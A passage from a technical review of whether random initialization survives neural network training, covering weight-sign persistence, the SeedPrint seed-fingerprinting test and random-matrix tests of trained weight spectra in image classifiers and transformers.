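| Start | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| End | 0.5 | −6 | 5 | −0.5 | 7 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Other seed | 2 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

Seven of the eight weights kept their signs, and the projection coefficient is $19.5/20$, or 0.98. But no weight kept its value, and the three that grew large were among the smallest at the start, so a coefficient near 1 does not show that the starting weights are intact. The cosine is 0.41, so $cW_0$ accounts for 17% of the squared norm. Measured against the other seed, the coefficient is −0.03, the cosine is −0.01 and half of the signs match.

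The coefficient is high because training pushed three weights further in the direction of their existing signs. The coefficient estimates the survival factor only when the updates are unrelated to $W_0$. The correlation between the starting and final magnitudes reveals the problem, because it is −0.75 here and would be 1 if the final weights were a shrunken copy of the starting weights.

### Signs that look like coin flips

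Sakai and Ichikawa studied weight signs because of the storage they take up in compressed models. They separated the signs from the magnitudes in three pretrained models, the language model TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat and the image classifiers ResNet18 and MLP-Mixer-B16. They then cut blocks of up to 256 by 256 signs from the largest matrices. The singular values of these blocks had nearly the same distribution as those of matrices with signs chosen by coin flip. General-purpose compression programs shrank the real signs by at most about 4%, but shrank a sign pattern made from a rank-two matrix by up to 96%.

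Learned structure can be harder to detect in small blocks, however. In the 4,096-wide matrix of the earlier example, the learned direction has strength 2, equal to the largest singular value of the random part. Inside a 256-wide block, the learned direction's strength falls to about 0.125, while the random part's largest singular value falls only to 0.5.

Sakai and Ichikawa also measured how well a low-rank matrix approximates each part. The following table shows the relative error after keeping the strongest 1/32 of the singular directions. The last row is a theoretical value for an untrained square Gaussian matrix, included as a random control.

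| Matrix | Signs | Magnitudes | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 0.934 | 0.571 | 0.908 |
| ResNet18 | 0.943 | 0.593 | 0.921 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.927 | 0.573 | 0.895 |
| Untrained Gaussian | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.94 |

They conclude that magnitudes are much more compressible than signs. The control gives the same gap without training. Magnitudes are never negative, so a constant matrix accounts for $2/\pi$, or 64%, of their squared norm when the weights are Gaussian. The learned structure appears in the last column, where the strongest 1/32 of directions hold 15–20% of the squared norm instead of 11%.

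Sakai and Ichikawa trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch and compared its weight signs with the initial ones throughout training to find out whether the random-looking signs came from training or initialization. The share of flipped signs rose early and stayed well below one half in the embeddings, every block and the output layer.

This was a short run on an artificial task. The model was 256 units wide and trained for 5,000 Adam steps on 4,096 synthetic sequences, at a learning rate of 0.0003. If every step had moved a weight by the full learning rate in a random direction, the weight would have drifted by about 0.02, which is also the standard deviation of the starting weights in the other language experiments. By the arccosine formula, such a random walk would leave about 74% of the signs unchanged. Most signs survived the run, but we would expect that even if the weights had moved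 at random.

### Why repeated flips are rare

The theory in *Sign Lock-In* describes a single weight during training. It defines an outer region, where the weight's magnitude is at least $\rho$, and a narrow zone around zero. A flip counts as effective if the weight leaves the outer region on one side and returns to it on the other. Sakai and Ichikawa set $\rho$ to 0.001, and the largest AdamW update they measured was 0.00024. No single step could therefore carry a weight from one side of the outer region to the other, so every effective flip had to pass through the zone around zero.

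Let $h$ be the probability that a weight enters this zone at all after first reaching the outer region. Suppose that each time it gets back to the outer region, the probability of entering the zone again is at most $g$, whatever happened before. The probability of at least $k$ entries is then at most $h\,g^{k-1}$. Each effective flip needs its own entry, so

$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ effective flips}) \le h\,g^{k-1} + \delta,$$

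where $\delta$ is the probability of an unusually large update. This is a geometric tail: each additional flip is less likely than the previous one by at least a factor of $g$. The bound says little about the first flip, because $h$ can be large.

The result depends on $g$ being below 1. Sakai and Ichikawa derive a value of $g$ for stochastic gradient descent, but it is informative only if a bound on the weight's total drift is smaller than the distance from the outer region to the zone. In their experiments that distance is below 0.001. With 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 and a loss that varies by only 1, the drift bound exceeds 1, and the formula gives a "probability" above 1. Longer runs make this worse because the drift bound grows with training length. The support for the geometric tail in real networks therefore comes from measured flip counts, not from this derivation.

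Counts of effective flips in small language models and image classifiers, trained at several learning rates, had close to geometric tails. Higher learning rates produced more flips, while larger batches made repeated flips rarer. A penalty that pulls weights towards zero can also make signs flip constantly, but this took a penalty coefficient of around 10,000.

### The large-scale evidence

Sakai and Ichikawa report that sign lock-in strengthens with model size from 32 million to 12.9 billion parameters. The estimated $h$ fell by nearly a factor of 10 over that range, and $g$ approached zero. But each model trained for only 1,000 steps, on one 64-character passage of Shakespeare at a time, so even the largest saw only 64,000 characters. The experiment shows that larger models flip fewer signs at the very beginning of training, under conditions quite different from those of pretraining.

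Number precision may have contributed too. The weights were stored in a 16-bit format in which neighboring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If the optimizer wrote its updates directly to those values, rounding would have discarded updates smaller than about 0.00006 to weights of that size.

Their appendix has a more relevant result, for Pythia-1B after 300 billion tokens. Among 200,000 tracked weights, the effective flips were distributed as follows:

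| Effective flips | Share of weights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84.0% |
| 1 | 12.7% |
| 2 | 2.6% |
| 3 or more | 0.7% |

A geometric model with $h = 0.16$ and $g = 0.21$ fits every row to within 0.03 percentage points. About 86.7% of the tracked weights ended on the side where they started, because they flipped an even number of times. That figure would hold even if the flips were counted from widely spaced checkpoints, because missing a pair of flips doesn't change whether the total is odd or even. The description of this test is brief and omits which layers the weights came from.

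### Pythia-1B and the decay formula

The decay formula in the previous section gave Pythia-1B a survival factor of 79% if its decay coefficient was 0.01 and 9% if it was 0.1. The sign count gives a rough way to choose between them. If the final weights are a shrunken copy of $W_0$ plus independent Gaussian changes, then for 86.7% of the signs to survive, the changes must be about 0.44 times the size of the surviving copy.

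With a decay of 0.01, the changes would be about 35% of the weights' original size, which is plausible. With a decay of 0.1, they would be only 4%, and the weights as a whole would have shrunk to a tenth of their original size with hardly anything learned. The count therefore fits 0.01 better.

The eight-weight example shows why this evidence is not conclusive. Signs can also survive because training pushes weights further from zero, and *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution* attributed most of the early weight growth in Pythia-70M to such updates. If the same happened in the 1B model, decay could have erased the random values while the signs remained.

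The count also limits how large the optimizer noise could have been. If every update had been an independent step of the full learning rate, a typical weight would have moved by about 0.07 over 143,000 steps, and fewer than 60% of the weights that started at size 0.02 or less would have kept their sign. The real updates must have been much smaller than the full learning rate or have largely cancelled each other. The random-walk estimate in the previous section therefore probably overstates the noise in a typical Pythia weight.

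The step-0 and final checkpoints of Pythia-1B would settle the question without any training. For each matrix, one would compute $c$, the cosine, the sign share and the correlation of the magnitudes, then repeat the calculation with starting weights from another seed. One would also compute $c(v)$ for input directions with different amounts of activation. For directions that training barely touched, $c(v)$ should be near 0.79 with a weight decay of 0.01 and near 0.09 with 0.1. The 70M model would distinguish the two coefficients even more sharply, since the predictions there are 0.46 and 0.0004.

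### Random signs that the network depends on

A sign that survives training is residue from the random initialization, but it usually still affects the layer's output. In the eight-weight example, the final weights of −6, 5 and 7 kept their signs from the random draw, and flipping any of them would change the output. Training adjusted the magnitudes to work with those signs.

Sakai and Ichikawa tested how freely a network can adapt in this way. Before training, they chose a sign pattern made from a random rank-two matrix. They kept the starting weights away from zero and penalized small weights so that most of the chosen signs would last. On a next-token prediction task, a model with 0.3 million parameters did worse under this constraint, with a best perplexity of 5.61 compared with 5.22 without it. In models with 4.8 to 512 million parameters, the difference was at most 0.09 in either direction.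 Large networks could evidently fit their magnitudes to a sign pattern not learned from data, at least on this small task.

### The favorite tokens of an untrained transformer

Weight comparisons don't show whether the starting values still influence what a network computes. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, looked for this influence in the outputs. They first gave untrained transformers sequences of random tokens and recorded which next token each model ranked highest. An unbiased model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would pick any given token about 0.002% of the time.

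A GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion random parameters strongly favored certain tokens. With one seed, it predicted token 23,062 for 4.0% of 64-token sequences and 6.4% of 1,024-token sequences. With another seed, it predicted token 20,694 for 5.2% and 10.2% of sequences at those lengths. Li and colleagues used the same embeddings for both seeds, so the difference came from the other layers. The effect was much weaker in a small LLaMA-style model, whose most common prediction never exceeded 0.09% and changed with sequence length, so not every transformer has a stable favored token for each seed.

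The bias comes from activation functions that treat positive and negative inputs differently. For example, the average output of a ReLU over random inputs is above zero. The next random matrix turns this constant average into a fixed direction that every input shares. Li and colleagues proved that, for one ReLU layer with random weights, the outputs for two unrelated Gaussian inputs have an expected cosine of $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. For tanh, which is symmetric, the expected cosine is zero.

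Attention amplifies the shared direction. At initialization an attention head roughly averages the tokens before it, and this averaging cancels the parts that differ between tokens and keeps the part they share. After one ReLU layer and one averaging step over $T$ tokens, the expected cosine between unrelated sequences is

$$\frac{T}{T+\pi-1},$$

which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. In a complete 12-layer model with random weights, the measured value was 0.46. It was 0.25 with only the feed-forward layers and close to zero with only attention. When they repeated the experiment with 100 random models, the token best aligned with the shared direction was the model's favorite 76% of the time.

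### Telling seeds apart after training

To test whether the bias lasts, Li and colleagues trained a model from seed 42 for one pass through OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They picked the 50 output dimensions with the strongest initial bias. For each dimension, they correlated the untrained model's outputs on 10,000 random sequences with those of each training checkpoint. As a control, they correlated the same untrained model with models trained from seed 123.

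The starting network's correlations with the models trained from it were small but consistently higher than the control correlations, although the two distributions overlapped. Training left a detectable trace of the starting function, but that trace does not dominate the model's responses, even to random inputs.

Their method SeedPrint turns this trace into a test of whether two models share an origin:

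1. Give both models the same random Gaussian vectors in place of token embeddings.
2. Find the hidden dimensions with the highest average output in each model, and keep those that appear in both lists.
3. For each shared dimension, compute the rank correlation between the two models' outputs across the inputs.
4. Test whether these correlations are higher than those from the same procedure applied to two matrices of random numbers.

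Li and colleagues ran the test on 12-layer LLaMA-style models from four seeds, trained on the same roughly 10 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a p-value below 0.01 as a match. The values below are from the Mann-Whitney test, one of the two they used.

| Models compared, four pairs in each case | Range of p-values |
|---|---|
| Two untrained models with different seeds | 0.34 to 0.57 |
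| An untrained model and the model trained from it | 0.000000001 to 0.003 |
| An untrained model and one trained from another seed | 0.10 to 0.49 |

All 12 decisions were correct. The other test, a t-test, gave a p-value of 0.035 for one pair in the last row, so the margin was not always wide. A very low p-value doesn't imply a large overlap, because a test with thousands of random inputs can detect a tiny correlation.

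SeedPrint also recognized a model after further training on children's stories or computer code, and it matched LLaMA-2-7B with versions that others had fine-tuned. Both models in each pair shared a long pretraining run, so these matches could come from weights learned during that run rather than from the random start. Only the comparisons with untrained models test whether anything from the random start survives pretraining, and they involve much smaller networks.

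The choice of inputs may explain part of the trace. Random vectors have components along directions that ordinary text rarely or never produces, and by the input-span argument, weights on those directions should stay close to their starting values. If so, SeedPrint may be detecting residue that has little effect on ordinary text. Repeating the test with real text would check this, as would using random vectors confined to the active subspace (the directions that hold nearly all the variance of the activations on real text).

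### Influence without residue

The starting weights can also determine where learned structure ends up, even if training later overwrites them. An informal forum write-up that has not been peer reviewed describes a possible case in a GPT-2-sized model. The embedding of the token "the" happened to start at −3.7 in coordinate 275, the most extreme value among its 768 coordinates. Because "the" makes up 3.4% of the training text, that single value pulled the coordinate's average activation below zero.

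On the first training step, the output layer used this coordinate to raise the scores of tokens that often follow "the". On the second, feed-forward neurons began pushing it further down for 98% of inputs. By step 600, an activation pointing entirely along this coordinate produced roughly the overall frequencies of tokens in the text, a sensible guess when the model is uncertain. Two other coordinates had related functions.

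A residual stream has no preferred axes by design, so in this account the random draw created a preferred axis. The evidence is a plausible chain of events in one training run, with no control run that redrew the starting value. If the account is right, comparing $W$ with $W_0$ would miss the effect, because the values along coordinate 275 could be entirely learned. To detect it, we would have to change the initial value for "the", retrain, and see whether a different coordinate took on the same role.

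## Testing for random structure when the starting weights are unknown

Most developers publish only the final weights of a model, so nobody outside can compute a projection coefficient or count preserved signs. Random-matrix theory offers a substitute. It predicts what the singular values and singular vectors of a large random matrix look like whatever the particular draw was, so we can compare a trained matrix with that prediction instead of with $W_0$. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, used a procedure with four steps:

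1. Fit the Marchenko-Pastur law to the bulk of the singular values.
2. Mark the singular values beyond the edge of the fit as outliers.
3. Compare the entries of each singular vector with a Gaussian distribution.
4. Check whether the gaps between neighboring singular values follow the pattern of a random matrix.

### The Marchenko-Pastur law and its edge

Let $W$ have $n$ rows and $m \le n$ columns, and let $q = m/n$. (If the matrix is wider than it is tall, transpose it.) Suppose the entries are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, and write $\sigma = s\sqrt n$ for the noise scale. As the matrix grows, its singular values fill the range from $\sigma(1-\sqrt q)$ to $\sigma(1+\sqrt q)$. Between these edges, $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$, their density is

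$$g(x) = \frac{\sqrt{(x^2 - x_{\min}^2)(x_{\max}^2 - x^2)}}{\pi q \sigma^2 x}.$$

The 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of the earlier examples has entries of size $1/64$, so $\sigma = 1$ and its singular values lie between 0 and 2, most densely near zero. If the matrix had only 1,024 columns, the singular values would lie between 0.5 and 1.5.

In a finite matrix the largest singular value fluctuates a little around the upper edge, following the Tracy-Widom distribution. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, therefore use a slightly higher threshold $\gamma_+$:

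$$\gamma_+^2 = \sigma^2\left[(1+\sqrt q)^2 + t\, n^{-2/3} q^{-1/6} (1+\sqrt q)^{4/3}\right].$$

The threshold uses a $t$ of about 0.45, so that a random matrix exceeds it 10% of the time. The correction moves the edge only from 2 to 2.001 for the 4,096-wide matrix and to 2.004 for a 512-wide one.

An error in $\sigma$ matters much more. If we underestimate $\sigma$ by 5%, the edge falls to 1.9, and about 55 singular values of a purely random 4,096-wide matrix count as outliers.

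### Estimating the noise scale

The simplest estimate of $s$ is the standard deviation of all the entries. This includes the learned part of the matrix, so the estimate is too high when the outliers account for much of the squared norm, and weak outliers then fall below the estimated edge.

Two other methods fit only the bulk. Bulk eigenvalue matching analysis, or BEMA, sorts the squared singular values, drops the largest and smallest fifths, and finds the scale at which the Marchenko-Pastur law best matches the rest. Gaussian broadening turns the spectrum into a smooth curve by replacing each singular value with a narrow bump. We then fit a Marchenko-Pastur curve with a free upper edge and height, take the lower edge from the smallest singular value, and refit $\sigma$ to the values between the two edges.

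Nishikawa and colleagues compared the two methods on small image classifiers. In the first layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, BEMA counted 226 outliers among 1,024 singular values and broadening counted 260. In a dense layer of another network, BEMA counted more, with 138 out of 500 to broadening's 117. Still, when they kept only the outliers in every layer of that second network, accuracy was 76.3% with either method.

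They also propose scoring a threshold by the estimated overlap between the outliers' singular vectors and those of the underlying signal. As they kept increasing numbers of singular values, the score's correlation with test accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.93. Computing the score requires assuming that the bulk is noise, so it can't be used to test that assumption.

A poor estimate of $\sigma$ can produce most of the outliers a test reports. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, counted outliers in the attention matrices of 11 pretrained models. They estimated the noise variance as the median squared singular value divided by $1+\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter side. For a square matrix of pure noise, this gives about a third of the true variance, which puts the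 edge at 1.14 instead of 2. The table compares their average counts per layer with the number of outliers the same rule would flag in pure noise of the same shape.

| Matrix | Shape | Flagged in pure noise | Flagged in the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,290 | 1,519 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, value | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,290 | 1,392 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,290 | 1,535 |
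| LLaMA-3-8B, key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 140 | 341 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 140 | 219 |

In LLaMA-3, several attention heads share one set of keys and values, which makes those matrices smaller. Dewage and colleagues interpret the drop in outliers in the value matrices, from 1,392 to 219, as a sign that sharing spreads the learned structure over many singular values. The control shows that most of the drop comes from the change in shape. The trained matrices always have more outliers than the noise control, so they contain some structure, but their outlier counts greatly overstate how much.

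We can also build a random control by shuffling the entries of the trained matrix, which keeps every value but destroys the arrangement. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) uses shuffled layers as its baseline. If a singular value still lies well past the edge after shuffling, it must come from the values themselves, such as a few huge entries, and not from their arrangement. The paper calls such outliers correlation traps and treats them as a sign of overfitting.

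### Singular vectors and level spacings

The singular vectors of a random matrix have no preferred coordinates. For a vector of length $m$, random-matrix theory predicts that the entries follow the Porter-Thomas distribution, a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt m$. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the actual and predicted entries and converts it to a p-value. A small p-value is evidence that the vector is not random.

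The standard version of the test assumes independent entries, but a singular vector's entries are dependent because its length is fixed at 1. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) corrected for this in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* by computing the gap for 50,000 random unit vectors and using those gaps as the reference. They then averaged the p-values over 15 neighboring singular vectors. In their random control, these averages stayed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

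In trained networks, the average p-values of the bulk singular vectors were often above 0.5. A few learned vectors with a nonzero mean can cause this, because all the other singular vectors must be orthogonal to them. When Staats and colleagues added a rank-10 matrix whose singular vectors had a nonzero mean to a random matrix, the average p-value of the bulk vectors rose to 0.71.

The test can miss learned directions in transformers. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so a learned direction may be spread across hundreds of coordinates, and its entries can then look Gaussian. The test would still find learned vectors that concentrate on a few coordinates or have a nonzero mean.

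The fourth step looks at the gaps between neighboring singular values. These tend to repel one another in a random matrix, so very small gaps are rare. To measure this, we first stretch the spectrum so that the average gap is 1 everywhere, which physicists call unfolding. The gaps $s$ should then follow the Wigner surmise,

$$P(s) = \frac{\pi s}{2}\, e^{-\pi s^2/4}.$$

Under this law, 0.8% of gaps are below 0.1, compared with 9.5% if the values were independent. A related measure, the number variance, describes how much the count of singular values varies between intervals of the same unfolded length. For intervals of length 10, it is about 0.9 for a random matrix and 10 for independent values.

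Both spacing measures are universal, meaning they give the same results for many kinds of random matrix, whatever the shape of the overall spectrum. Thamm and colleagues value this universality, but it also makes the measures a weak test for learning. Three networks they trained in very different regimes all matched the random-matrix predictions.

### How strong a signal must be to show

Suppose that the trained matrix is a random matrix plus one learned piece $\theta uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors. A theorem by Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, which Nishikawa and colleagues use, determines where the learned piece appears in the spectrum. With $\sigma = 1$ and a square matrix, it produces an outlier only if $\theta > 1$, and the outlier appears at

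$$\gamma = \theta + \frac1\theta.$$

For a matrix of another shape, the threshold for $\theta$ is $\sigma q^{1/4}$. Noise also makes the outlier's singular vectors differ from the true $u$ and $v$. For the square matrix, the squared cosine between each of these vectors and the true one is $1 - 1/\theta^2$.

| Strength of the learned piece | Largest singular value | Squared cosine with the true vector |
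|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 (the edge, no outlier) | 0 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

A learned piece of strength 1.5 produces an outlier near 2.17, and the learned direction makes up only a little more than half of the outlier's vector, in squared length. A piece of strength 0.9 produces no outlier, so the spectrum would look exactly as it did before training, and no singular vector would point to $v$. This piece can still have a large effect on the network, because it supplies about 45% of the output's squared length for the input $v$, compared with 80% for the earlier update of strength 2.

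These are limits for very large matrices, but they hold well at ordinary sizes. Nishikawa and colleagues planted signals of strength 3 and 2 in random 500 by 1,000 matrices and measured squared cosines of 0.941 and 0.860, where the theory predicts 0.940 and 0.861.

The theorem covers a small, fixed number of learned pieces. If training added hundreds of weak ones, they would widen the bulk, and a fit with a free noise scale could account for much of the widening with a larger $\sigma$.

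We can also run the calculation backwards, to estimate the original strength from the position of an outlier:

$$\theta = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\left(\tfrac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)^2 - q - 1 + \sqrt{\left(\left(\tfrac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)^2 - q - 1\right)^2 - 4q}}.$$

For an outlier at 2.17, the formula gives a strength of 1.5. Staats and colleagues left out the factor $1/\sqrt2$ when they printed this formula in their 2022 filtering study. Using their version would increase the largest singular values instead of reducing them.

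### Image networks

Thamm and colleagues ran these tests on networks that classify images. Their main example had three hidden layers of 512 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10 by stochastic gradient descent with momentum and no weight decay. After training, most singular values still fit a slightly modified Marchenko-Pastur curve, with some larger values beyond it. The gaps between singular values passed the Wigner test in every layer they checked, including the dense layers of the larger networks AlexNet and VGG. Most singular vectors passed the Porter-Thomas test, and those with the largest singular values failed it most clearly. They concluded that most of each matrix had stayed random.

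They also trained the small network with three output scales, using the factor $\alpha$ that controls laziness.

| Regime | Test accuracy | Singular values | Singular vectors that fail the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 52.7% | many large outliers | largest and smallest |
| Typical ($\alpha = 1$) | 55.2% | some large outliers | largest |
| Lazy ($\alpha = 5$) | 50.4% | almost unchanged | none |

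The lazy network classified 50.4% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, although its second hidden layer passed every test for randomness. When Thamm and colleagues reset that layer to its starting weights, accuracy fell to 42.3%, so the layer's small changes had added about eight percentage points. The singular vectors of the difference $W - W_0$ revealed the learned part, but computing the difference requires the starting weights.

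In their filtering study, Staats and colleagues tried to use the boundary between bulk and outliers to improve networks. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 after randomly shuffling some of the labels, which forces a network to memorize the wrong ones. In the first hidden layer of a network trained on correct labels, the 14.3% of singular vectors with singular values above 2.3 failed the Porter-Thomas test. The Marchenko-Pastur fit ended near a singular value of 2.

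Removing the smallest singular values one by one showed where the networks stored the labels. In a convolutional layer trained on correct labels, training accuracy held until about 90% of the singular values were gone, but with entirely random labels it dropped sharply after 30%. In networks trained with 40% random labels, setting about 90% of the singular values to zero improved accuracy on new images by up to 2.5 points. Shrinking the large singular values with the formula above raised the largest gain to 6 points. Training much longer removed the benefit, apparently because the general rule and the memorized labels then mixed in the same part of the spectrum.

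Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because they cover modest image classifiers. But in the filtering study, the intermediate singular values held the memorized labels even though their singular vectors passed the test for randomness, so the test can miss learned structure.

### When training leaves the spectrum unchanged

*Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* shows how much the optimizer alone can affect training. The paper compares four ways of training the same two-layer network, with 1,500 hidden neurons, from the same starting weights on 2,000 synthetic examples with 1,000 inputs each. For comparison, the linearized version of the network had a test error of 0.319.

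| Optimizer | Learning rate | Test error | Final spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5 | 0.364 | unchanged |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | 0.369 | unchanged |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | 0.238 | bulk and one outlier |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | heavy tail |

The first two networks explained over 60% of the variance in new examples without any visible change in their spectra. The paper proves why this can happen when gradient descent trains only the first layer and that layer is wide enough for the data. If the weights are scaled so that a typical singular value is around 1, the distance they move during training stays bounded as the network grows. The squared changes in the singular values can't add up to more than the square of that distance, so the average change goes to zero as the number of singular values grows.

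The same argument allows a single singular value to change a lot, so the proof doesn't exclude outliers. In the experiments, an outlier appeared once the learning rate passed a threshold, and its singular vector lined up with the direction that generated the labels. The detection limit is the same kind of threshold.

The spectrum at the end of training also depends on the spectrum at the start, which need not follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. Garbers and Oh (2026), in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, gave GPT-2-style models starting matrices that imitated the scale and singular values of pretrained ones. They trained each model for 90,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1. If the learning rate never exceeded that value, the decay formula implies that at least about 7% of each starting weight would survive.

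Training overwrote only part of the imposed spectra, and the final models still differed depending on their starting weights. They performed similarly, with validation perplexities of 21.68 for standard starting weights and between 21.93 and 22.24 for the three imitations, though each method had only one run. Treating every departure from the Marchenko-Pastur law as learned would have wrongly attributed to training some structure that the designers had put in the starting weights.

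### Small singular values in transformers

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, found that BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B do not follow the pattern suggested by work on image networks, in which the largest singular values hold what a network learned and the rest are noise.

They compared each matrix with the Marchenko-Pastur law and measured how well its input directions matched the main directions of variation in the layer's activations. For each singular vector, they took the largest cosine with any eigenvector of the activation covariance. In BERT's 768 dimensions, a random vector should reach only about 0.12. In one feed-forward matrix, the value was above 0.5 for the outliers and considerably lower inside the bulk.

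| Matrix | Large outliers | Small outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | yes, in Pythia and Llama | key and value in Llama |
| Attention output | almost none | none |
| Feed-forward, into the hidden layer | yes | yes, in all three models |
| Feed-forward, out of the hidden layer | yes, in Pythia | yes in Pythia, hardly any in Llama |

A small singular value can be an outlier because most of these matrices are not square. The singular values of a 4,096 by 1,024 random matrix start between 0.5 and 1.5, so if one ends at 0.2, training has probably weakened the matrix's response to that input direction. In a square matrix, many singular values start near zero, so another small one would not stand out.

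Staats and colleagues then removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from all Pythia matrices of one type and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing the largest tenth always hurt the most. In the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth hurt more than removing a tenth from the middle. The attention-output matrices were the least sensitive overall.

Staats and colleagues found that small singular values mattered more after they fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning kept the final accuracy within the spread of five random seeds, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. They suggest this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether small singular values matter.

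Their interpretation of the attention-output matrices is less well supported. They describe these matrices as close to their random starting state because the spectrum fits the Marchenko-Pastur law. But in Pythia, the matrices' largest singular vectors already matched the activations after 1,000 steps, and the match weakened later. Training had evidently added structure early and then removed or moved it, so the final spectrum is not simply that of untrained weights.

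Dewage and colleagues also removed singular values, from four larger models, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%.

| Model | What they removed | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | all flagged outliers, 34% of the singular values | 62.7% | 26.9% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | as many bulk values as there were outliers | 45.8% | 32.9% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 7,013 bulk values of the value matrices, or 21% | 66.0% | 25.4% |

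The first row is weak evidence that the outliers are special, because removing the strongest third of any matrix would do great damage. The last row is more informative because the removed values all lay below an edge that the noise estimate had already set too low, yet removing them reduced the model to guessing. Dewage and colleagues look for outliers only above the bulk, so what they call bulk may include the small outliers that Staats and colleagues found in Llama's value matrices.

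Removing bulk singular values can harm a network even if training never changed them. In an appendix to the transformer study, Staats and colleagues trained an image classifier whose first two layers stayed frozen at their random values. It reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% when all layers were trained. They then removed singular values from those two layers in each network until 80% of the sum was gone. The fully trained network still reached 50%, while the one with frozen layers fell to chance. Its later layers had learned to use the particular random signals they received, so the network depended on the leftover randomness.

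### Power laws

Martin and Mahoney reject the split into noise and outliers for large, well-trained networks. Their theory, heavy-tailed self-regularization, treats a layer's squared singular values $\lambda$ as following a power law,

$$\rho(\lambda) \sim \lambda^{-\alpha},$$

so that the tail extends smoothly from the bulk and there is no edge to find. The heavy tail comes from correlations that training builds into the weights. The exponent serves as a measure of quality that needs no data, and it has predicted trends in the accuracy of published models. Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, derive the measure from statistical physics. They identify $\alpha = 2$ with ideal learning and with a boundary between generalizing and overfitting, and they report good agreement with their theory's assumptions in a three-layer network.

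Researchers disagree about whether the tails are power laws. A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Thamm and colleagues measured the local slope along the tails using the Hill estimator, and in most networks they found no long stretch where the slope was constant. They then formally tested eight layers and rejected the power law in six. The exceptions were a convolutional layer of a small network and the last dense layer of AlexNet. Thamm and colleagues consider a fitted exponent a useful summary of a spectrum but not a real property of its tail.

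This result does not refute the use of $\alpha$ as a quality measure, because an exponent could still rank models well even if the power law is only approximate. Heavy tails can also arise without learning, which is a more serious problem for finding leftover randomness. Weights drawn from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces huge values, have a heavy-tailed spectrum before training. *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* describes a trained network with heavy-tailed weights that predicted worse than a constant guess. In its better networks, the singular vectors of the tail lined up with the features that generated the labels, and the paper concludes that this alignment determines performance. The shuffling control can distinguish a tail made by a few huge weights from one made by correlations.

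### Three sources of a random-looking bulk

A bulk that passes every test could be initialization residue, noise that the optimizer added or memorized detail. When two independent random matrices are added, the result is also random and their variances add, so the spectrum shows only the total variance. For example, suppose three matrices are each 4,096 wide with entries of standard deviation $1/64$. Training left the first unchanged. In the second, weight decay shrank the starting values to 22% of their original size, and optimizer noise brought the entries back to $1/64$. In the third, noise has completely replaced the starting values. Initialization residue makes up 100%, 5% and 0% of their squared norms, but all three have singular values between 0 and 2 and Gaussian singular vectors.

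Memorized detail can also look random, as the random labels did in the filtering study. Thamm and colleagues point out an extreme case, where a network learns to perfectly copy a "teacher" network with random weights. Its weights would pass as random even though they were all learned.

Knowing the training recipe narrows the possibilities. For example, a square matrix of width 4,096 initialized with a standard deviation of 0.02 starts with its edge at 2.56. If the survival factor is 79%, pure residue would have its edge near 2.02. A fitted edge close to 2.02 is consistent with residue. If the fitted edge is far from 2.02, either something else makes up the bulk or the assumed recipe is wrong. In a run like Olmo 3 7B, weight decay leaves less than a billionth of the starting values, so a random-looking bulk in any decayed layer can't be residue.

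Comparing two checkpoints from late in training would help separate residue from optimizer noise. The cosine between them stays at 1 for a frozen component but falls for noise, which is gradually replaced. With a learning rate of 0.00015 and a weight decay of 0.1, we would expect a cosine of about 0.74 for noise at checkpoints 20,000 steps apart. Even if the cosine is near 1, the bulk could be either residue or memorized detail that gradients keep renewing.

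## Finding activation directions that no input produces

The spectrum of a weight matrix can suggest that the matrix is random, but it does not show whether the directions the matrix acts on ever occur in the network's activations. The reachable set is the set of all activation vectors that allowed inputs can produce at a given point in the network. A weight component that acts only on vectors outside this set never affects the output.

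### Missing directions and missing regions

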